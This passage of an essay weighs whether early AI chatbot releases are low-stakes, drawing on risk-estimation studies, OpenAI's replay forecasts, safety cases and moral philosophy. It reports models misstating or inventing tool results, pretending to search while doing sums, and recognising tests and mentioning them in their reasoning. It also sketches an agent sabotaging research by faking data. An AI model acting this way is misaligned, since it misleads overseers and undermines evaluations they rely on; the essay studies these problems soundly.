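Testers also need to ask the same question many times, because a chatbot may answer it differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without using any tricks to get round their safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of them.

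Drawing 10,000 replies to every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also developed a method that needs fewer. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected its replies, and weighted each harmful reply by p/q, where p is the probability that the original model would write it and q is the probability that the altered one would. For example, a harmful reply with a 1 in 10 chance from the altered model and a 1 in 10,000 chance from the original counts as a thousandth of a case. Averaging these weights over all the replies, with harmless ones counted as zero, gives an estimate of the original model's rate of harm. With 500 replies, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. An ordinary test of 500 replies would miss a harm that rare about 95% of the time.

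They also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. A precise figure for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when millions of people put the question in their own words. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address part of this problem by predicting how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to get a bad reply. For each test request, they estimate p, the probability of a bad reply, and convert it to a score of −ln(−ln p). Among the most dangerous requests, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

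One study used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86 per cent of its forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy would help a developer decide whether a safeguard needs more work. But a tenfold error could mean ten victims instead of one, and the method assumes that users' requests will resemble the test requests.

### How well tests predict what users meet

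In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in current pre-release tests and how they behave in use. They argue that some tests don't measure what they are meant to, and that no tester can foresee every way a general-purpose system might fail. In one study they cite, researchers trained models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms appear only during deployment.

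That inference goes too far, because the researchers found the errors by experimenting on the models. The study shows that the standard tests missed the problem and that a better test could find it.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from OpenAI, where Williams and colleagues tried to predict how often new models would misbehave. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. An automated grader then counted several kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates. The study covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

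They settled the final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the results. The table gives some of the rates, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe assistance involving self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
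| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The forecasts caught the threefold rise in false claims about tools but missed the rise in emotional reliance. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage reliance slightly less often than the previous model, but it did so about two and a half times as often. Their worst forecast was for what they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while pretending to search. This was 21 times as common as they had predicted. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, and engineers may be able to fix those differences.

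Across three releases, replaying conversations correctly predicted whether the rate of misbehaviour would rise or fall in 84 per cent of the cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older tests, which reuse prompts that have caused trouble before, can be compared with replaying only for nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and extremism. Replaying correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes of that size in this content, compared with seven for the older tests. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the forecasts from replaying were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. They were usually more accurate than that assumption when the rate changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

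Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for models to recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked which were tests. It flagged at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. It flagged replayed conversations about as rarely as real ones. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

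A model that can tell it is being tested when asked may not think about this while answering, or behave differently if it does. But in two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. Good behaviour in such tests is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use than it might seem.

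The replay method tests a new model without exposing anyone to it, but it works best with conversations from people who used an earlier model. Supporters of early release can fairly count this as learning from deployment. Opponents can reply that a developer which already has such conversations has less reason to experiment on new users. The first release of a new kind of product has no earlier conversations to replay, although volunteers could supply some. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who had agreed to share them, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations.

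Testing before release can still miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. The researchers suggest including more risky conversations in the replay, then correcting the estimate for their overrepresentation. This would help only if the failures occurred in conversations that someone could identify as risky.

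### Harms nobody looked for

A report that a test found no harm means little unless readers know how hard the testers looked, how many people they studied and for how long. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes this point about drug trials. The rule of three can account for how hard the testers looked. If they recognise only a share s of the cases in front of them, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n). A developer that recognises one case in ten therefore needs ten times as much exposure to reach the same bound. If it doesn't recognise the harm at all, s is zero and no number of trials is enough.

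The same applies to learning from release, where a company that isn't looking for a harm may never notice it. For the harm that occurs once in 10 million user-weeks, a company with 100 million users needs about two days to be 95 per cent sure of noticing it if it recognises every case, but about three weeks if it recognises only one in ten.

Testing before release can't find some harms, including those that arise only when much of society uses a system, those that come from uses nobody has invented yet, and those that are extremely rare and don't cluster in any situation a tester could identify. Weidinger and colleagues give an example from medicine, where reports after release helped to reveal heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination. Officials issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

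Weidinger and colleagues also describe failures of medical devices that differed by patients' race. These too came to light after release, in an incident database, but the remedy was guidance on including a fairer range of patients in tests before release. Better trials could probably have found much of the problem earlier. OpenAI's checks on its April 2025 update to ChatGPT had a similar gap, because they included no specific test for excessive flattery.

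Defenders of early release can object that this is hindsight, since any harm looks testable once somebody has described it. The objection has some force for calculator hacking, which was not an obvious thing to test for. But Williams and colleagues later found it by running an open-ended automated audit on replayed conversations, so developers can find some problems they haven't listed. The researchers call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

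The objection is weaker for emotional reliance. In March 2025, Weidinger and colleagues cited press reports from 2023 and 2024 of chatbots fostering it. A developer testing a chatbot that spring didn't need to discover the danger through its own users, although it might have needed data from them to learn how common the problem was. If a developer says only release could have revealed a harm, it should be able to show what it tested for, how many trials it ran and how rare a failure those trials could have caught.

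## What makes the stakes of a release low?

Even good testing misses some harms that users later discover, and the stake-based approach accepts this as long as the stakes are low. But people who call a release low-stakes may be judging it by any of five measures: the worst harm one interaction could do, the risk to each person, the expected total harm, the harm that can't be undone, or how the harm compares with what future systems could do. A release that looks harmless by one measure can still look very harmful by another.

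Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users and a fault that causes one death per 10 million user-weeks. Its developer takes eight weeks from the first death to fix the fault. Testing can easily miss a harm that rare, so the developer may well have launched without knowing about it. These numbers aren't an estimate for ChatGPT or any other real product.

The fault kills 10 people a week, for a total of 80 before the fix. Someone who used the faulty chatbot for a whole year would have about a 5 in a million risk of dying from the fault. Suppose also that 1 per cent of users, perhaps people in a mental health crisis, bear 90 per cent of the risk. Nine of the ten weekly deaths would then occur among a million people, whose yearly risk would be about 1 in 2,100.

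| Measure | The invented chatbot | Are the stakes low? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome of one interaction | A death | No |
| Risk to the average user | About 5 in a million a year | Fairly |
| Risk to the most exposed 1 per cent | About 1 in 2,100 a year | No |
| Expected total harm | 80 deaths before the fix | Depends on the threshold |
| Harm that nobody can undo | All 80 deaths | No |
| Harm compared with future systems | Tiny beside a catastrophe that kills millions | Yes |

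### Compared with future systems

In The Singju Post's transcript, *OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI, Safety and Power* (2025), Altman's phrase "relatively low" follows a remark about an "exponential curve" along which the stakes increase, so he is comparing current stakes with later ones. This is the only measure by which the stakes are clearly low. OpenAI had made the same comparison a month earlier, when it wrote that "the stakes grow higher" as AI becomes more powerful.

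Altman was probably right in the sense he meant. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated four days after the talk, reports that even without safeguards, the company's most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. But OpenAI added that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would be. If so, the period of relatively low stakes was nearly over.

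Comparing the harm a system could do now with the harm a more powerful one could do later is a good way to decide when to risk a mistake. If developers are bound to make a certain mistake once, they should make it with the weaker system. But the comparison doesn't show whether the present harm is acceptable, because any harm is small next to a large enough one. A chatbot that killed 10,000 people a week would still have low stakes relative to a system that might kill everyone. And the worse the future catastrophe people fear, the more present harm would count as low stakes.

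A supporter of early release can reply that its purpose is to prevent the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, a lesson that lowered its probability by 1 in 12,500 would save 80 lives on average, as many as are lost to the invented fault. This argument is serious, but it concerns the benefits of learning, and a developer who relies on it has to show that the release would provide relevant lessons. A developer who finds out that a chatbot can deepen a lonely person's despair, for example, may learn little about stopping bioterrorism.

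### The risk to each person

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has published rough limits on how much risk an activity may impose on an individual. Its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as "broadly acceptable", meaning that regulators wouldn't usually ask for further action. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit, it sets the upper limit at 1 in 10,000 a year. People will tolerate risks between these two levels in return for benefits, provided that the risks are properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed periodically. HSE calls these figures guidelines, and it drew them up with industry in mind. The same idea is still central to how the UK's nuclear regulator, the ONR, makes decisions.

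The average user of the invented chatbot faces a risk of 5 in a million, which is towards the safer end of the tolerable range. The risk is low, but under HSE's standards someone should still have assessed it. A developer that had never looked for the fault would not meet the conditions.

Hardly anyone faces the average risk, though. For the most exposed 1 per cent of users, the risk is nearly five times HSE's upper limit, which makes the chatbot unacceptably dangerous for them. Among the other 99 million, there is one death a week, so each has a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.9 million, well below the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable.

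HSE knew that averages could mislead in this way. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of dying from a gas accident, averaged over the British population, was about 1 in 1.5 million. People were still concerned, with good reason, because some landlords skipped simple safety checks to save money and put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain also began licensing commercial adventure centres, even though the historic risk of death was low. HSE explained that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that offer such activities to the young.

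The developer can fairly reply that the yearly figures apply only if the fault lasts all year. If it lasts eight weeks, the average user's risk is less than one in a million, and the most exposed users' risk is about 1 in 14,000, just inside HSE's limit. Fast correction can therefore meaningfully reduce the risk to the people in most danger, as the stake-based approach assumes.

But this works only if such faults are uncommon. The most exposed users would pass HSE's limit after a little over 11 weeks of exposure in a year, so a second fault of the same kind would put them over it. If a developer released a new version every eight weeks, each with a comparable fault, its users would face the full yearly risk no matter how quickly it fixed each one.

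### The total

Total harm grows with the number of users, even if each user's risk stays the same. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). With nine times as many users, the invented chatbot would kill 90 people a week and 720 before the fix.

A smaller release reduces the total number of deaths, but not in proportion to the number of users. Suppose the developer recognises the fault only after ten deaths and then needs seven weeks to fix it. With 100 million users, the ten deaths occur within one week, and another 70 people die during the repair. With a million users, the ten deaths occur over almost two years, and on average fewer than one person dies during the repair. The smaller release prevents nearly all the deaths during the repair, but none of the ten that occur before the developer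 recognises the fault. To prevent those as well, the developer has to recognise the danger from something other than deaths, such as the chatbot's unsafe replies.

AI companies' own thresholds for total harm are much higher than this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves "severe harm" for thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The invented fault would take nearly four years to kill 2,000 people, even if nobody ever fixed it. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise refers to "expected harm at severe scale" in its policy on AI that could manipulate people.

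OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, has a lower threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths "arising from a single incident". HSE has a similar criterion for major industrial sites. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 people intolerable if the chance is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The invented chatbot kills 50 people in five weeks, but one at a time and in different places, so those deaths would never reach OpenAI's threshold unless the company counted the fault itself as the incident.

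There are reasons to treat a disaster that kills 50 people differently from 50 separate deaths. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals or devastate a town, and it leaves no time to learn from the first death before the fiftieth. But the separate deaths add up to the same number, and they are easier to miss because no single event draws attention to them.

HSE also normally rules out a risk above its upper limit, whatever the benefits. If the fault went on for a year, the invented chatbot would exceed that limit for its most exposed users, even though it would easily pass a cost-benefit test. In 2001, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million for cost-benefit analysis. At that value, the 80 deaths would cost 10p per user-week, so even a small benefit to each user would outweigh them, if benefits to some people can make up for the deaths of others at all.

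### One interaction, and losses that nobody can undo

People have to consider how probable a harm is as well as how bad it could be. The invented chatbot is not low-stakes if we judge it only by the worst it could do, but neither is a car, a kitchen knife or a packet of aspirin. Almost any useful product can kill somebody, so a rule based only on the worst outcome would forbid nearly everything.

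A judgment that the stakes are low also depends on what counts as one interaction. In his Senate testimony, Raine described harm that built up over several months, as ChatGPT went from helping his son Adam with homework to being his confidant and closest companion. By his count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. If his account is right, a developer that judged each reply separately would have missed much of the danger, which came from the replies' combined effect.

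Conversations with chatbots are also becoming less separate from one another. At TED, Altman described a new memory feature that would let ChatGPT get to know a user "over the course of your lifetime" and perhaps become a companion. AI systems that carry out tasks are working for longer periods, which gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, one such model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured, and the company paused access to it. OpenAI took this as further support for iterative deployment. Because only people inside the company were using the model, the episode also shows that a developer can learn from use without exposing the public.

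Whether anyone can undo the harm matters as much as its size. Suppose the hypothetical fault deleted a file that the user could restore, instead of causing a death. Eighty people would each lose a few minutes before the developer fixed it, and hardly anyone would object to the developer learning this way. Altman's argument is strongest for harms like these, which are probably the great majority of what goes wrong with a chatbot.

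Withdrawing a bad version protects future users but can't help the 80 who have died. OpenAI considers irreversibility in its *Preparedness Framework*. It tracks a risk most closely only if, among other conditions, the harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied. But the risk must also involve harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, so a single irreversible death isn't enough.

### Christiano's definition

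The most exact definition of low stakes comes from research on training AI systems. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), proposed calling the stakes low when "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In that case, only the system's average behaviour over long periods matters, and those periods are much longer than its developer needs to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, retraining changes its behaviour before anything irreversibly bad happens.

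Christiano wanted to divide a hard problem into easier parts. Developers must give a system a good objective and make sure it behaves well in situations that were not in its training. If no single mistake does much harm, they can postpone the second task, because they can train the system on new situations as they arise.

The formal version concerns a system that makes T decisions in a row. The symbol ρ (rho) stands for the largest loss any one decision could cause, assuming the system behaves perfectly afterwards. The delay k is the number of decisions the system makes before its developer can retrain it on the results of a given decision. The system can therefore do at most ρk damage before correction takes effect, and the stakes are low if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

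If the developer could score every decision perfectly, and the training method met certain mathematical conditions, the system's total shortfall compared with an aligned one would be at most a constant times ρk√T after T decisions. If the constant and ρ are both 1 and k is 10, the shortfall is at most 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and at most 10,000 after a million decisions, or 0.01 per decision. The average shortfall therefore falls towards zero, even though the total can keep growing.

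The bound also shows why delay matters. For the first 100 decisions in this example, it is no lower than the loss from getting every decision as wrong as possible, so it guarantees nothing. In general, with the constant at 1, the bound starts to be useful after k² decisions, so a delay ten times as long requires a hundred times as many decisions.

The mathematical conditions don't hold for neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, although Christiano expected these networks to behave in roughly the same way. He also thought that a low-stakes situation could still go badly wrong in thousands of small steps if people didn't understand what the AI was doing. Months of conversation with a chatbot might go wrong this way, even if no single message mattered much.

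### A safety case that depends on low stakes

Four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have since built a detailed argument on Christiano's condition. Their paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), outlines how a company might argue that an AI agent can safely do AI research for it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, the danger is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking data.

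The company would train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct, a model that imitates human judges decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. The argument for safety has four steps. First, the agent has learned to debate well. Second, debating well requires honesty, so the agent makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases. Third, further training during use keeps its error rate below a limit, ε. Fourth, errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in the setting where the agent is used.

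The researchers design the setting to keep the stakes low. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in that time and at most one in 1,000 is bad. If sabotage requires 100 bad actions, the agent can't succeed with at most ten, even if it chooses them to do as much harm as possible. But if five are enough, the low rate of bad actions doesn't rule out sabotage.

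Buhl and colleagues say their argument fails in high-stakes settings. A few errors there can do great harm, so the claim that the setting tolerates errors is false by definition. The claim that the error rate stays steady also fails, because the company can't wait for retraining to correct an agent that behaved well in training and then changed. Buhl and colleagues expect that low stakes "probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems", and they don't think current techniques can make the argument strong even when the stakes are low.

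A public chatbot lacks the protections that lower the stakes for an agent sealed in a company's data centre. The company resets the data centre between runs so that errors can't accumulate, whereas a chatbot's memory carries information from one conversation into another. The sealed agent also has no contact with the outside world. The company would run a separate copy to advise its researchers, and that copy would need its own safety argument, covering dangers such as persuasion, misleading advice and overreliance. ChatGPT is much more like the adviser than the sealed agent.

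They also consider what happens if training never removes all the errors. If a fraction ε′ remains, the bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T), and the added term grows in direct proportion to use. Similarly, if the fix to the invented chatbot removed only nine-tenths of the harm, one person a week would still die. After 80 weeks, these deaths would equal the 80 that came before the fix.

### From training to public release

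Christiano devised his definition for training AI systems, so applying it to a product release extends it. The result depends on what counts as a decision. If each user-week is one decision, and the worst decision could kill one person, then ρ is one death and k is the 800 million user-weeks that pass before the fix. That makes ρk 800 million deaths, eight times the number of users.

The calculation shows how demanding the definition is, even though the result is absurd as a forecast. The definition covers the worst a system could do, however unlikely that is. A developer who meets that standard doesn't need to know how often things go wrong, because a small number of failures wouldn't matter much. The invented chatbot doesn't meet it, so its developer is relying on deaths being rare.

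A supporter of early release could treat each week of running the chatbot as one decision and use the expected loss instead of the worst-case loss. Then ρ is 10 lives, k is 8, and ρk is 80 lives, which may look small compared with everything that matters to 100 million people. But the developer would need to know the death rate, which it may be unable to estimate before release. It would also have to choose to measure society's loss, even though a single death was enough to make the stakes high for Raine's family. Christiano's phrase about what "we" care about doesn't settle whose loss to measure.

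A developer could instead bring a chatbot closer to the original definition by limiting the worst harm it can do, as Buhl and colleagues did with their sealed data centre. For instance, the developer could turn off memory for teenagers, or pass a conversation to a trained person when the user mentions suicide. Such limits can help even if the developer doesn't know how often the fault occurs. They won't eliminate the possible loss, because some users in danger never mention it.

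## Why would severe harm to a few people call for assessment first?

The invented chatbot would easily pass a cost-benefit test despite killing 80 people. Many people find that conclusion repugnant, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it without also condemning cars, aeroplanes and vaccines, which kill a few people for the benefit of many. Critics of early release need a moral argument for giving special weight to severe harm. They also need a rule for what developers should do when nobody yet knows whether the harm will happen, and many of them turn to the precautionary principle for one.

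### Can many small benefits outweigh a death?

The best-known case against adding up benefits in this way comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Jones is in the transmitter room of a television station, where electrical equipment has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse in that time. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him now, no matter how many people are watching. Bertram doubts that most people would agree.

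*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains Scanlon's contractualism, a theory based on what people could justify to one another. An act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so they can't add their complaints together. And nobody can reasonably object to a burden if every alternative would put a much greater one on somebody else. Suppose that killing Bob would spare ten million people slight discomfort. A contractualist compares Bob's complaint about being killed with the strongest complaint any one of the others could make, which is about slight discomfort. Bob's complaint is stronger, and would be even against ten billion people, because none of them would feel more than slight discomfort.

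Refusing to add complaints together is much less plausible when both sides have a lot to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from John Taurek in which the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. All six have the same complaint against drowning, so a contractualist seems to have no reason to save the five rather than the one, and could just as well toss a coin. One reply is that the lone swimmer's claim cancels out the claim of one of the five, leaving the other four claims unopposed.

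Derek Parfit described cases that this reply doesn't cover. Suppose a woman called Blue and a million other people will all die at 30. We can give Blue 40 more years, or give all of them five more years each. Blue stands to lose the most, but Parfit thought it clearly false that we should help only her.

Critics of early release can accept Parfit's point and still hold a more modest rule, that small benefits can't add up to outweigh a death, though severe losses on both sides do add up. On this rule, the minutes a chatbot saves its users can't make up for a suicide, but the lives it saves might. A sceptic can fairly object that any threshold for how large a harm must be before it counts will look arbitrary for cases close to it, but a suicide is far above any plausible threshold and the loss of a few minutes is far below.

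The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson reaches a similar position in *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), where he objects to weighing a society's total risks against its total benefits. His example is a polluting factory that benefits Sweden as a whole, while its neighbours bear all of the health risk and get a much smaller share of the gains. Hansson would require reasons for exposing a particular neighbour to the risk, not only reasons for thinking the risk worthwhile overall.

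*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) starts from the presumption that nobody may expose other people to risk, and considers what can override it. A benefit to somebody else is not enough. But if every risk had to benefit the person who bore it, nobody could drive, because a stranger's journey does nothing for the pedestrians it endangers. People can, however, exchange risks. The pedestrians may drive too, and someone who lives near one factory may buy what another makes. In his final version, Hansson permits a risk only if it belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the advantage of the person exposed. He added "equitable" because a system might put nearly all the danger on a class of workers and leave them only marginally better off than outside society.

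A chatbot that endangered mainly people in a mental health crisis would probably fail this test, even if those users gained slightly from it overall. But Hansson doesn't say how much of society to count as one system, and the result can depend on that choice. A company could point out that the same users benefit from medicines, roads and other AI products, and almost any risk looks fair when enough other benefits are counted with it.

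### Judging a risk beforehand or afterwards

Scanlon's theory is easiest to apply when everyone knows who will suffer. Before a release, a developer knows at most that someone will probably suffer. Contractualists disagree about how to treat such a risk, and *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains the disagreement with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick.

A virus will kill a million children unless we give them a vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying.

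Frick defends ex ante contractualism, which judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. Suppose death is worth 0, full health 10 and life with a paralysed leg 8. For any one child, Vaccine 1 is worth 8, and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Vaccine 2 is therefore in every child's interest, and whatever happens, we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child. Ex post contractualism judges a policy by what will actually happen to people. About a thousand children will die if we choose Vaccine 2. Nobody knows which ones, but each will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so an ex post contractualist chooses Vaccine 1.

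Most parents would surely want Vaccine 2, which counts heavily in Frick's favour. His view also explains why it matters who is at risk. A third vaccine would save 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for a thousand whom doctors can already identify. Frick prefers Vaccine 1 to it, because those thousand children would have no chance of being saved by the third vaccine.

Rüger thinks ex ante contractualism gives too much weight to what people don't know. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he will shoot. If he shoots at Zeta's box, which is made of ordinary glass, she will die. If he shoots at the other 25 boxes, their thicker glass will stop the bullets, but it will shatter and disfigure the hostages inside, lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. A contractualist should save Zeta. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody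 knows who is behind the ordinary glass. Shooting at that box gives each hostage a 1 in 26 chance of dying and an expected well-being of about 9.62. Shooting at the others gives each hostage an expected well-being of about 9.52. On Frick's view, you should now have the villain shoot at the ordinary glass and kill the person behind it. Rüger doesn't see why making the boxes opaque should make that right.

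The example should worry anyone who defends a release on the ground that it is in each user's interest beforehand. A developer that doesn't know which users its chatbot endangers can say this of every user, but might not be able to if it found out. But Frick doesn't excuse all ignorance. He permits a vaccine that will fail for certain unidentified children if identifying them would be very expensive, and he appeals to "justifiable limits" on what people must spend to find out. Ignorance doesn't excuse a developer that could have identified the endangered users cheaply. So although ex ante contractualism permits many risky releases, it also requires developers to look for the people in danger before release.

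The vaccines' risks and benefits fall on the same children, but in Endörfer's imagined case of air travel, the people who live under flight paths never fly. Ex ante contractualism still permits flying, because a tiny risk of being hit by debris is a smaller burden than giving up air travel. Ex post contractualism seems to forbid it, because debris will eventually injure someone severely, and that person will lose more than any single passenger gains. Critics object that ex post contractualism would forbid many ordinary activities.

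Endörfer limits the ex post view to foreseeable harms, roughly those that each of n people has a 1 in n chance of suffering. He treats this as near certainty that somebody will suffer, but the probability is only about 63 per cent. For that probability to reach 95 per cent, each person's chance must be about 3 in n, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. With 100 million users, that is about 1 in 33 million. A pilot that exposed 100,000 users to the same individual risk would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of harming anyone. An ex post contractualist could therefore accept the pilot and object to the full launch, even though each user faces the same risk in both.

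### A release that saves more people than it kills

Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot for medical advice. Each year it saves 100 of them by recognising the signs of a heart attack and causes the deaths of 20 others by making suicidal users worse. If nobody can tell beforehand who will be in which group, the chatbot lowers each user's risk of death by 1 in a million through the first effect and raises it by 1 in 5 million through the second. The release is therefore in everyone's interest, so ex ante contractualism permits it.

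Ex post contractualism doesn't clearly forbid release either. Somebody dies whatever the developer does, so the strongest complaint on each side is a death. If equal complaints cancel out, as in the reply to Taurek, the remaining 80 lives count in favour of release. A contractualist who thinks it is worse to kill than to let die could still side with the 20.

Now suppose that all 20 deaths will occur among a million users in crisis, and that the 100 people the system saves are among the other 99 million. Each user in crisis faces an added risk of 1 in 50,000, while each of the others gains a 1 in 990,000 chance of rescue. Beforehand, users in crisis have the strongest complaint, by a factor of about 20, so ex ante contractualism now forbids the release, although it usually permits more than ex post contractualism does. Ex post contractualism still compares deaths with deaths, so its verdict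 doesn't change.

This assumes that the users in crisis gain nothing else from the chatbot. At HSE's 2001 value of £1 million for preventing a death, avoiding a 1 in 50,000 annual risk of death is worth £20 a year. If these users would pay more than that for the chatbot's help with everyday tasks, the release could be in their interest, and ex ante contractualism would permit it. Anyone who thinks this is a poor answer to the family of one of the 20 has a reason to prefer the ex post view.

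The developer may have a better option than releasing the chatbot to everyone or withholding it. If the developer could recognise the users in crisis and pass them to a trained person, it might save the 100 without losing the 20. Contractualists of both kinds would prefer this, and so would someone who simply counts lives. But the developer can't choose this option without knowing who is in danger and why.

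Compensation could also make a risky activity easier to justify. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a plane. Rahul Kumar, who defends the ex ante view, would permit commercial flights if airlines took due care and people like Jeb had a claim to compensation. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why Jeb should get the full amount. If his complaint was only about a one in a million chance of losing an arm, he seems to be owed only a millionth of what an arm is worth. An ex post contractualist can demand full payment for an injury. But nobody can compensate a person who has died, so of Kumar's two conditions, only due care can protect people who might be killed.

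### What waiting costs

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think contractualists ignore most of the people involved. If a developer spends a year assessing a system that would have saved 100 lives that year, 100 people die, and their families lose as much as the family of anyone the system might have harmed. These deaths are easier to overlook because nobody can name the people who would have lived. Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint*, which the American policy analyst Adam Thierer co-wrote, attributes up to 15,000 deaths to the US Food and Drug Administration's delay in approving misoprostol, a drug for gastric ulcers, in the early 1980s. It also cites a model in which a 5 per cent regulatory delay to driverless cars leads to 15,500 more road deaths, and a 25 per cent delay leads to 112,400 more.

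Consequentialists can also defend adding up small benefits. If 100 million people each save an hour, they gain about 11,400 years in total, and most of what people value comes in small amounts like this. Nearly everyone accepts such trades in practice. People drive to the seaside for pleasure, knowing that some of the millions who do so will kill a pedestrian. Hansson fairly sets out another argument, based on the long run, before criticising it. If 400 people a year will die on the roads when seat belts are optional and 300 when they are compulsory, making them compulsory saves 100 lives a year, and a government that always minimises expected deaths will save a great many people over many such decisions.

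Hansson replies that fairness can justify greater total harm. In his example, a chemical factory has a gas leak that only one repairman can fix. If the manager sends him in, he has a 90 per cent chance of dying. If the manager releases the gas instead, 10,000 neighbours each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so about ten will. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send the repairman. He may be right, but about nine more people would die on average. Fairness to one person is a much stronger reason to accept greater total harm when the others would lose only a little convenience.

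Delay does far more harm with some products than with others. Misoprostol treated a dangerous illness, and driverless cars would replace drivers who kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, but a homework helper doesn't replace anything that dangerous. The figures in *Counterpoint* also leave out the people whom cautious regulators protected from bad drugs.

Suppose a system has a 20 per cent chance of containing a fault that would kill ten people a week for eight weeks, and an assessment has a 50 per cent chance of finding it beforehand. The assessment saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 8 lives on average. If the system would save one life a week, the assessment is worth making as long as it delays deployment by less than eight weeks. If the system would save 20 lives a week, the assessment is worth making only if the delay is less than three days.

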